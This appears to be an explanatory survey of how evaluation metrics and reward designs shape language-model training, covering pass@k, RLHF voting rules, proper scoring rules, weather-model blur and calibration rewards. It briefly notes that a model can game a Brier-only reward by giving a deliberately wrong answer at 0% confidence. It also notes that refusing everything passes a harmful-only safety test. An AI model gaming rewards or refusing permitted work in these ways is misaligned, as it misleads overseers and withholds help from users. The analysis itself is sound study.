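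| Policy | Accuracy | Pass@2 | Both attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

The mixture has the highest possible pass@2, but always answering A gives the highest accuracy and the best chance of getting both attempts right. Pass@k therefore rewards a model for spreading its guesses when it is unsure, while accuracy and all-k success reward it for repeating its most likely answer.

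Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. A training update that makes the model better at one question can make it worse at others, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. They call this negative prompt interference. If getting better at the hardest questions makes the model worse at the rest, pass@k can give the hardest questions enough weight to lower overall accuracy.

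For instance, suppose a model solves nine questions 90% of the time and a tenth only 10% of the time, and that getting better at the tenth makes it worse at the other nine. Average accuracy gives the nine easy questions a total weight of 9 and the hard one a weight of 1, while pass@8 gives the nine a total weight of about 0.000007 and the hard one a weight of 3.8. Training on pass@8 therefore improves the model on the hard question almost regardless of what happens to the others.

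Barakat and colleagues proved that when this conflict occurs, a small enough update for pass@k raises pass@k and lowers accuracy. If the interfering questions are all harder than the rest, the conflict always occurs once k is large enough. If no question interferes with the average, pass@k training can't cause this kind of loss, however large k is.

They then looked for interference in two reasoning models on problems from the MATH benchmark. In one test, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones, so the update for pass@k would have lowered average accuracy. The test included only problems the model solved less than 5% or more than 85% of the time. Leaving out the problems in between makes a conflict easier to find, so the result doesn't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary training data.

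The researchers did five full training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 and tested the results on 500 problems. As predicted, average pass@8 rose, from 83.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell, from 70.1% to 67.7%. The updates for the two scores began to conflict within the first 125 steps, before most of the accuracy loss. The researchers didn't do a matching run that trained for accuracy, so something else in the training setup may have lowered accuracy. Walder and Karkhanis's comparisons make that less likely to be the whole explanation.

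### Loss of variety

Most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains for average accuracy, which does not reward a model for keeping a second way of solving a problem once the first one works. *What Broke & Why* describes the usual result as higher pass@1 and sometimes lower pass@k, because the model stops trying unlikely approaches that occasionally succeed.

Researchers therefore often use pass@k with a large k to check whether training has reduced variety. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, argue that this check is unreliable. For a given question, pass@k depends only on p. A model that is right half the time using one method has the same pass@k as one that is right half the time using ten.

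They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems with GRPO and, separately, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the shortest of its own correct answers.

| | GRPO | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Share of three-word sequences that are distinct, right solutions only | 0.436 | 0.512 |
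| Accuracy | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

Variety fell in all three GRPO runs and rose in all three runs with the other method, but pass@8 and pass@32 were about the same. Much of the difference in the variety of final answers arose because GRPO produced fewer wrong ones. Comparing only correct solutions is more convincing. GRPO's wording was 15% less varied, or 14% after the researchers cut all solutions to the same length, though these figures come from only two runs per method.

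The experiment could also have missed a real difference of two or three points in pass@8 or pass@32. And it doesn't show that rewarding average accuracy caused the loss of variety, because the two methods differ in several other ways. Rath and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO made two larger models' outputs less predictable, so even the direction of the effect may depend on the model and the task.

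Less varied wording in arithmetic solutions probably does little harm. Losing variety matters more in medicine, where a doctor may want several plausible diagnoses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give several different answers in one response, with a point for each correct answer. When only one answer can be correct, this amounts to rewarding pass@k directly.

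On a set of diagnosis problems, the researchers scored the correct diagnoses among three answers. The model trained with the new reward scored 0.79, while three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer scored 0.62. The accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. But it also fell to 42% when the researchers asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses, so the loss seems to come from the format rather than the new reward. On programming problems, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%.

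### Requiring every attempt to succeed

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind launched a benchmark that rewards consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 432 of the questions are private.

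To pass a family on the main score, a model must answer all four versions correctly in repeated attempts. The five best models had 96% to 98% accuracy on single attempts but passed only 85.8% of families on average. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would pass even fewer, about 61%, with four attempts at each of four questions. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved mistakes in visual perception.

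How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects the gap. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so these are simple questions on which models had already been unreliable. The number of attempts and the number of related versions are also arbitrary, and increasing either can lower a model's score but never raise it.

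The benchmark is too new to know how it will affect training. Judging by the formula for all-k success, if developers used the main score as a reward, training would focus on questions models already answer correctly most of the time. That could make the models more reliable, but it would provide almost no signal on questions they rarely solve.

### Combining the preferences of many raters

Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a clear explanation, have no answer that a computer can check. For these, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

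The reward model usually assumes that

probability of preferring X to Y = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the reward for X minus the reward for Y. This is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response one reward that applies to everyone, and treats disagreement between raters as noise. In practice, raters often disagree because they want different things.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when developers pool raters' preferences to fit a reward model, the rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own reward.

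*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. The best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards must rank responses by their actual average win rates.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

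| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats B and C head to head, but B has the highest Borda count because every rater prefers it to C. If C's reward is 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These rewards imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B.

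If the developers leave C out, A wins with 0.6 to B's 0.4. Although no rater ranks C first, including it can give B the highest reward, but only if C appears in the comparisons more than half as often as each of the others.

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. Suppose a model starts equally likely to give each response, and training multiplies each response's probability by e^(10 × reward). When the comparisons include C, the model becomes about 21 times as likely to give B as A. Without C, it becomes about 58 times as likely to give A as B.

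Developers might make this choice without noticing. Raters usually compare responses sampled from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues point out that these often include many near-copies of the same answer. The number of copies can change the rewards, even though it depends on how the developers sampled and filtered the responses rather than on people's preferences.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% who prefer A could make A win by falsely ranking B last.

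### Mixing two kinds of preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot:

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
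|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling made the reward model almost as good at judging helpfulness as one trained only on helpfulness, but it still preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreaks. One remedy was to predict a range of possible rewards for each response and judge the response by the low end. The best version preferred the harmful response for 13.4% of the jailbreaks and agreed with raters about helpfulness 66.2% of the time.

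This early experiment shows that a single reward can hide a conflict between two goals. It is weaker evidence about Borda count itself, because other ways of combining the data could also have given a result between the two extremes. The researchers also tested reward models rather than chatbots trained with them.

### Other voting rules

An option that beats every other option head to head is a Condorcet winner. A is the Condorcet winner in the example, but Borda count does not choose it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of preferences, with five people choosing among three colors, to argue that RLHF can produce counterintuitive results.

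A small difference in how developers prepare the data can change the voting rule. If several raters judge each pair, developers can keep all the votes or record only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems do the latter. Fitting rewards to the majority choices ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins both its contests and comes first, so recording only the majority's choice changes which response training favors, even though it looks like removing noise.

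Developers can also change the rule by choosing a different loss for the reward model. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the raters' pairwise choices. Its experiments used artificial preferences, so they don't show how a chatbot would change. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that collecting preferences from a broader group changes who gets a vote but doesn't by itself fix the voting rule's problems.

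Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't give each response a single reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes it as equivalent to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. This rule assigns probabilities to the responses so that no alternative would win more than half its comparisons against a response drawn with those probabilities. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule always picks it.

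*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how far different rules can fall short of the highest possible average satisfaction. Its bounds depend on β, which measures how strongly a rater's choice between two options depends on their difference in value. When β is large, the best possible average satisfaction can be about β/2 times what maximal lotteries achieve, and no other rule has a better guarantee. For Borda count, the worst-case ratio is at least about β and may grow as fast as β². These are worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction RLHF loses in practice.

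According to the same paper, Chatbot Arena also fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different preferences, so in effect it ranks models by Borda count. Adding or removing a weak model could therefore change which of two strong models ranks higher. If a developer used such a ranking to choose which model to release, the voting rule would affect the released model's behavior through selection.

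### Whether any rule is neutral

In voting theory, a rule is neutral if it treats all the options alike, so that swapping two options' names swaps their places in the result. Borda count, the Copeland rule and maximal lotteries are all neutral in this sense, but each still influences whose preferences prevail.

Arrow's theorem rules out one attractive standard. With three or more options, no rule for turning everyone's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

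- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It ranks X above Y if everybody does.
- Its ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- It doesn't simply follow one person's ranking.

Borda count fails the third condition in the example because C affects the ranking of A and B. The Copeland and Kemeny rules can fail it too, as An and colleagues note. Maximal lotteries assign each option a probability rather than a rank, but irrelevant options can still affect those probabilities. Suppose three equal groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each option then beats one rival and loses to the other, and a maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. If C is removed, A beats B two to one and is chosen every time.

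The rules also favor different kinds of responses. In the original example, 40% of raters rank A last, while every rater ranks B first or second. Borda count favors widely acceptable responses like B, which may be a good compromise or merely bland. Majority-based rules favor A even if the minority strongly dislikes it.

Maximizing average satisfaction can give a few people with extreme preferences too much influence, though it might seem fairer because it accounts for how strongly people feel. It also can't be done reliably from comparisons, because a rater's choice doesn't show how much better the chosen response is. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the highest average value.

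The choice of rule matters less when raters broadly agree and differ only through random mistakes. If those mistakes follow the same pattern for every response, Borda count generally gives the same ranking as average satisfaction, and majority-based rules should usually agree with both. Developers could therefore check for consistent disagreement among raters before choosing a rule. If they find it, they have to decide whether the model should favor compromise, follow the majority or give different people different answers.

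## Proper scoring rules

Accuracy and pass@k grade a model's answers but don't measure its confidence in them. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the actual outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives them a worse expected score. For a language model, the stated probability is usually its confidence that its own answer is right.

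*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that dishonest forecasters couldn't exploit.

### Honest reports under three scores

Let p be the probability a forecaster believes and q the one it states. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − y)², and lower is better. Its expected value is

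p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. As q increases, the expected score changes at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), so it falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. This makes the logarithmic score strictly proper too. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Stating 99.9% for something false gets a penalty of about 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the logarithmic score, and stating 100% gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

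Absolute error, |q − y|, looks just as reasonable, but its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is a straight line in q, so the best report is always at one end. A forecaster who believes 30% should say 0%, and one who believes 70% should say 100%. These are the expected scores for a model that is 30% sure of its answer:

| Stated confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
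|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a more absurd case. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone will draw one of them. A forecaster who gives each color a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3. A forecaster who gives each color a probability of 0 has a total error of 1 whichever ball comes out, even though one of the colors is certain to appear.

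### The convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, and they all have the same structure. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a general version of a result that goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. It is easiest to state for rewards, where higher is better. Apart from technical conditions, a rule for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when there is a convex function G such that

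reward if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

reward if it doesn't = G(q) − qG′(q)

A function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines, and G′(q) is the slope of the tangent at q. At a corner, any line that touches the graph there without crossing it can serve as the tangent. The rule is strictly proper when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

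*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the rewards with the tangent to G at the stated probability. The tangent's height at 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the reward if it doesn't. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(p) = −p(1 − p). The tangent at 0.4 has a height of −0.36 at 1 and −0.16 at 0, matching the rewards −(1 − 0.4)² and −0.4².

The picture also contains the proof. If the forecaster believes p and states q, the expected reward is the height of that tangent at p:

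G(q) + (p − q)G′(q) ≤ G(p)

The right-hand side is the forecaster's expected score for an honest report. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so no other report can have a higher expected score. For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

### Every proper rule is a mixture of cutoffs

A score with a single cutoff can also be proper, though not strictly. Levinstein's example is a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Given how much she dislikes getting wet and carrying the umbrella for nothing, she should take it if the chance of rain is above 2/5. After rescaling, her loss is 3/5 if it rains and she left the umbrella at home, 2/5 if she carried it on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. The score depends only on which side of 2/5 her forecast falls, so forecasts of 50% and 90% get the same score because she takes the umbrella either way.

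With a general cutoff t, the loss is

- 1 − t if the event happens and q is at most t
- t if the event doesn't happen and q is above t
- 0 otherwise

*A general method for comparing probability assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that, subject to technical conditions, proper rules for yes-or-no events are weighted mixtures of these single-cutoff scores. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to forecasts of quantities. A mixture is strictly proper if every interval of cutoffs has some weight. A stated probability falls on the wrong side of every cutoff between it and the true belief, so only an honest report falls on the right side of all the cutoffs.

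This connects properness to grading that penalizes errors, which sets a correctness threshold t. If a benchmark awards 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for an error and 0 for abstaining, its grading is a single-cutoff score, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on whether the answer is right, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. A benchmark with one fixed penalty therefore rewards a model for revealing whether its confidence exceeds t, but not for revealing anything more.

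Now suppose the benchmark averages over all values of t from 0 to 1, with equal weight. A model with stated confidence q answers whenever t is below q, so its average score is

right answer: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2 = ½[1 − (1 − q)²]

wrong answer: ∫₀^q (−t) dt = −½q²

This score is the negative Brier score plus one point for a right answer, all multiplied by ½. At 30% confidence, a model's expected score is 0.045 if it reports 30% and −0.135 if it reports 90%. Averaging over thresholds means the designer doesn't have to pick one, but they still have to choose how much weight each gets.

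### Mean, median and mode

Many losses ask for a single forecast of a quantity instead of a probability. The best forecast then depends on which feature of the forecaster's belief the loss picks out. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of no rain tomorrow, a 25% chance of 2 mm and a 35% chance of 20 mm:

| Loss | Best forecast | Feature of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7.5 mm | Mean |
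| Absolute error | 2 mm | Median |
| Right or wrong | 0 mm | Mode |

Expected squared error equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, so forecasting the mean minimizes it. With absolute error, raising the forecast slightly reduces the error if the outcome is higher and increases it if the outcome is lower. These effects balance at the median, where neither side has more than half the probability. Right-or-wrong grading rewards only an exact match, so the best forecast is the most likely outcome.

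Absolute error fails on stated probabilities for the same reason. A yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0, has a median of 1 or 0 unless the two are equally likely. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ma and colleagues rewarded language models for a small absolute difference between their confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. This reward isn't proper, but smoothing should make the distortion milder. If the target were the share of right answers in eight attempts, a model with a 30% chance of success would get the highest expected reward by stating 25%, the median of that share.

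For some features of a belief, no loss always makes the true value the best report. Waghmare and Ziegel give the variance as an example. Someone certain of 0 mm and someone certain of 10 mm both have a variance of zero, so a loss that always made the true variance the best report would make zero best for both. Zero would then also be best for someone who gives each amount a 50% chance, because that person's expected loss for any report is the average of the other two, even though the variance of that belief is 25. A loss can, however, make the true mean and variance the best report when the two are reported together. Waghmare and Ziegel recommend work by Lambert and colleagues and by Gneiting as starting points on this subject.

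### Why AI weather forecasts blur

Early AI weather models usually produced a single forecast and were trained on squared error, which rewards predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. Its forecast of winter storm Eunice, made three and a half days ahead, was too smooth and underestimated the storm's strength.

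Suppose a storm will raise the wind speed by 10 units at one of two places, and each is equally likely. These are the squared errors, added over both places:

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Full storm at one place | 100 |
| Half-strength storm at both places | 50 |
| No storm | 100 |

A forecast that puts a full-strength storm in the wrong place receives a penalty of 200, half for predicting a storm that didn't come and half for missing the one that did. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The forecast with the best expected score is two weak storms, which the forecaster knows won't happen.

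Subich and colleagues derive the general effect in a few lines. Suppose the weather varies with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast varies with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with only 60% of the natural variation has an expected error of 0.64, while one with realistic variation has an error of 0.80. Small weather patterns are harder to predict than large ones, so they fade most.

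Researchers commonly check for blur by measuring how much variation a forecast contains at each scale, according to *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025). *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) evaluated ten AI weather models on 30 starting dates and found that all those trained on squared error had too little energy at small scales.

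To test a fix, Subich and colleagues rewrote the squared error so that smoothing a forecast no longer reduced its penalty for misplaced weather, then fine-tuned GraphCast with the new loss. Its effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which its forecasts contain realistic detail, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved. The fine-tuned model had more training than the original GraphCast it was compared with, but this is unlikely to explain the sharper forecasts, because training on longer forecasts tends to increase smoothing.

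This is a clear case of absorption, because the loss causes the blur and changing the loss largely removes it. The blur is a problem for someone preparing for a storm, who needs to know how strong it could be, but the mean may be good enough for someone who wants the best estimate of tomorrow's temperature at one place.

Model selection can also favor blurry forecasts. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compared a model trained on squared error with one trained on a loss that separates weather maps into patterns of different sizes. The squared-error model's temperature and humidity forecasts varied too little at intermediate scales, and the new loss corrected much of this. The squared-error model still generally had a slightly lower root-mean-squared error against surface observations, so a team choosing on that score alone would keep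 the blurrier model.

### Scoring a whole range of forecasts

A model can also produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together represent the uncertainty. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, E means the average over those draws, and lower scores are better. The subtracted term prevents the score from rewarding an ensemble that collapses to a single value. The CRPS equals the Brier score for the question "will the value be at most x?", added up over every possible x, which is why it is proper.

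At either place in the storm example, the wind will rise by 10 or not at all. An ensemble that always predicts 5 has a CRPS of 5. One that predicts 0 half the time and 10 the other half has a CRPS of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the model no longer gains by merging the two possibilities.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained a model directly on a version of this score. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that the model's medium-range forecasts were better than those of the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times.

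But the CRPS doesn't guarantee sharp maps, because it scores each location separately, as *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) explains. If a storm could hit either of two places, an ensemble with half its members showing the storm at both places and half at neither gets the same score as one with half showing it only at the first place and half only at the second. Adding up proper scores for separate locations therefore gives a proper score for the whole map, but not a strictly proper one. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained on the CRPS have too little small-scale variation, and adds a term to the loss that scores patterns of different sizes. ECMWF's researchers tried a similar remedy in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) and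 got more realistic small-scale variation without making the forecasts less accurate.

### Scoring only the disasters

A proper scoring rule can stop being proper when evaluators choose which cases to count after seeing the outcomes. Suppose a newspaper reviews storm forecasts only after storms. If a forecaster believes the probability of a storm is p and reports q, the Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if a storm comes and zero otherwise, so the expected penalty is p(1 − q)². The forecaster can minimize it by forecasting a 100% chance of a storm every day. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster judged this way has to choose between honesty and a good reputation.

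Giving disasters extra weight has the same effect, but milder. If storm days count ten times as much as other days, a forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of a storm gets the best expected score by saying 53%. A safety test with only harmful requests has a similar flaw, since a model can pass it by refusing everything.

Evaluators can fix this by weighting the questions instead of the outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan introduced in 2011. It still adds up Brier scores for "will the wind speed be at most x?", but gives each x a weight that the evaluator chooses in advance. If only speeds above 30 meters per second have weight, the score doesn't measure how well a forecaster distinguishes a calm day from a breezy one. But a forecaster who predicts a hurricane on a calm day still gets a worse score for the false alarm.

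Even this repair can't fully test forecasts of the rarest events. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that two forecasts can have arbitrarily close expected scores while differing completely in how quickly extreme outcomes become less likely.

Other small changes can also make a proper score improper:

- **Missing outcomes.** In medical studies, some patients leave before anyone knows how long they survived. Researchers adapted the CRPS and the Brier score to such data, but Rindt and colleagues showed in 2022 that commonly used versions weren't proper.
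- **Comparison with a baseline.** Meteorologists often report how far a forecaster closes the gap between a simple reference forecast and a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery note that this generally makes a proper score improper, though for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting disappears as the number of forecasts grows.
- **Risk aversion.** Properness assumes that forecasters care only about their average score. Under the Brier score, stating 50% always costs exactly 0.25, which may appeal to someone who fears a very bad result. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows how to correct for a known degree of risk aversion. Contests between forecasters raise a related problem, since someone who needs to finish first may prefer a gamble.

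### What calibration error misses

Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure of calibration for language models, isn't a proper scoring rule. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is right 60% of the time can get a perfect ECE of 0 by stating 60% confidence for every answer.

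Compare that model with one that has some idea of what it knows. It states 95% for half its answers and gets 90% of those right, and states 25% for the other half and gets 30% right. Both models are right 60% of the time overall:

| | Always says 60% | Says 95% or 25% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.153 |

The model that says 95% or 25% is far more useful, because it tells the user which answers to check, but its ECE is worse. Waghmare and Ziegel give a formula that explains the difference:

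expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different chances of success, and uncertainty is the expected score from always stating the overall success rate. For the more useful model, the Brier score is 0.0025 (miscalibration) − 0.09 (discrimination) + 0.24 (uncertainty). ECE measures only miscalibration, and in different units.

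The problem shows up in practice. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared ways of estimating the confidence of a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One method was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. Another used the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Separation here is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

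| Method | ECE | Brier score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Always 63% (calculated) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The probe has a much better ECE than the answer probability, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. A constant prediction of 63% would have beaten it on both ECE and the Brier score. The answer probability is more informative but badly overconfident. Overconfidence is easier to fix, because developers can map the probabilities to lower values without changing their order.

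ECE also depends on how answers are grouped by stated confidence, which is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a model states 61% confidence in answers that are right 69% of the time, and 69% confidence in an equal number that are right 61% of the time. With ten groups of equal width, all these answers fall in the 60–70% group, their errors cancel out, and ECE is 0. With groups half as wide, ECE is 0.08.

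### What a proper rule leaves open

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they differ in how much they penalize other reports because they weight cutoffs differently. Levinstein notes that the Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, while the logarithmic score weights a cutoff of t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. The spherical score, also strictly proper, weights cutoffs near 50% most heavily.

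The right weights depend on the decisions people will make. Whether a house has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of burning down matters a lot to someone buying insurance, so a rule that stresses low probabilities makes sense. For a picnic, it hardly matters whether the chance of rain is 2% or 4%, so cutoffs near the middle should count most.

The choice of proper scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks first. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, scored ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 world events. One forecaster came third under the Brier score but last under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalized a few extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The winner under the logarithmic score came fourth under the Brier score, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15. The small sample may exaggerate the disagreement, but Waghmare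 and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

Evaluators can check how much the choice of proper scoring rule matters by comparing forecasters at every cutoff, as Ehm and colleagues recommend. If one forecaster is better at all of them, every proper rule gives the same ranking. If each is better at some cutoffs, evaluators have to decide which cutoffs matter.

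A model in training is also an imperfect forecaster, so the rule can affect which mistakes it keeps. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. This is how much expected score it loses by stating 90% or 50%:

| Rule | Loss from saying 90% | Loss from saying 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic | 0.154 | 0.082 | 1.9 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 2.8 |
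| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.8 |

The ratios are more informative than the sizes, because multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change which report is best. Tan and colleagues use the last two rules as rewards for language models. The hybrid penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and Overconfidence-4 does the opposite.

The hybrid can arise from how the penalty is scaled. Kalai and colleagues' version gives 1 for a right answer and −t/(1 − t) for an error. At any single threshold, this creates the same incentives as giving 1 − t and −t, because the two versions differ only in scale. But averaging equally over all thresholds produces different rewards. The 1 − t and −t version gives half the Brier-based reward, while Kalai and colleagues' version gives the hybrid, which is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Their version gives high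 thresholds more weight, so it penalizes overconfidence more.

Tan and colleagues trained language models with a range of these rewards on HotpotQA and mathematics problems. As expected, rewards that were more lenient toward overconfidence tended to produce models with higher stated confidence.

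## Rewarding an answer and its stated confidence together

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards a language model for stating honest confidence in whatever answer it gives, but not for giving a good answer. Because the model also chooses the answer, it can give one that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score. A weather forecaster can't do the same, because the forecaster has no control over whether it rains.

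### When a wrong answer scores best

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the model honestly states p. If the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, the model earns on average

−p(1 − p)

This is 0 whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that is 90% sure of its answer has an expected reward of −0.09, so it would score higher by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

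The obvious repair is to add a point for a right answer. The average rewards for honest confidence are then

correctness plus Brier: p − p(1 − p) = p²

correctness plus logarithmic: p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
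| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An answer that is more likely to be right always earns more with the Brier score, but with the logarithmic score, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less than a deliberately wrong one.

Damani and colleagues use correctness plus the Brier score as the reward in reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They prove that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true chance of being right. The proof also covers other proper scores if the bonus for a right answer is large enough.

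Suppose a model states 10% confidence in an answer. Its Brier penalty is 0.81 if the answer is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, so being right raises the penalty by 0.80. The bonus of 1 for a right answer more than offsets this. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are 2.30 and 0.11, which differ by more than the bonus. That difference grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is always large enough.

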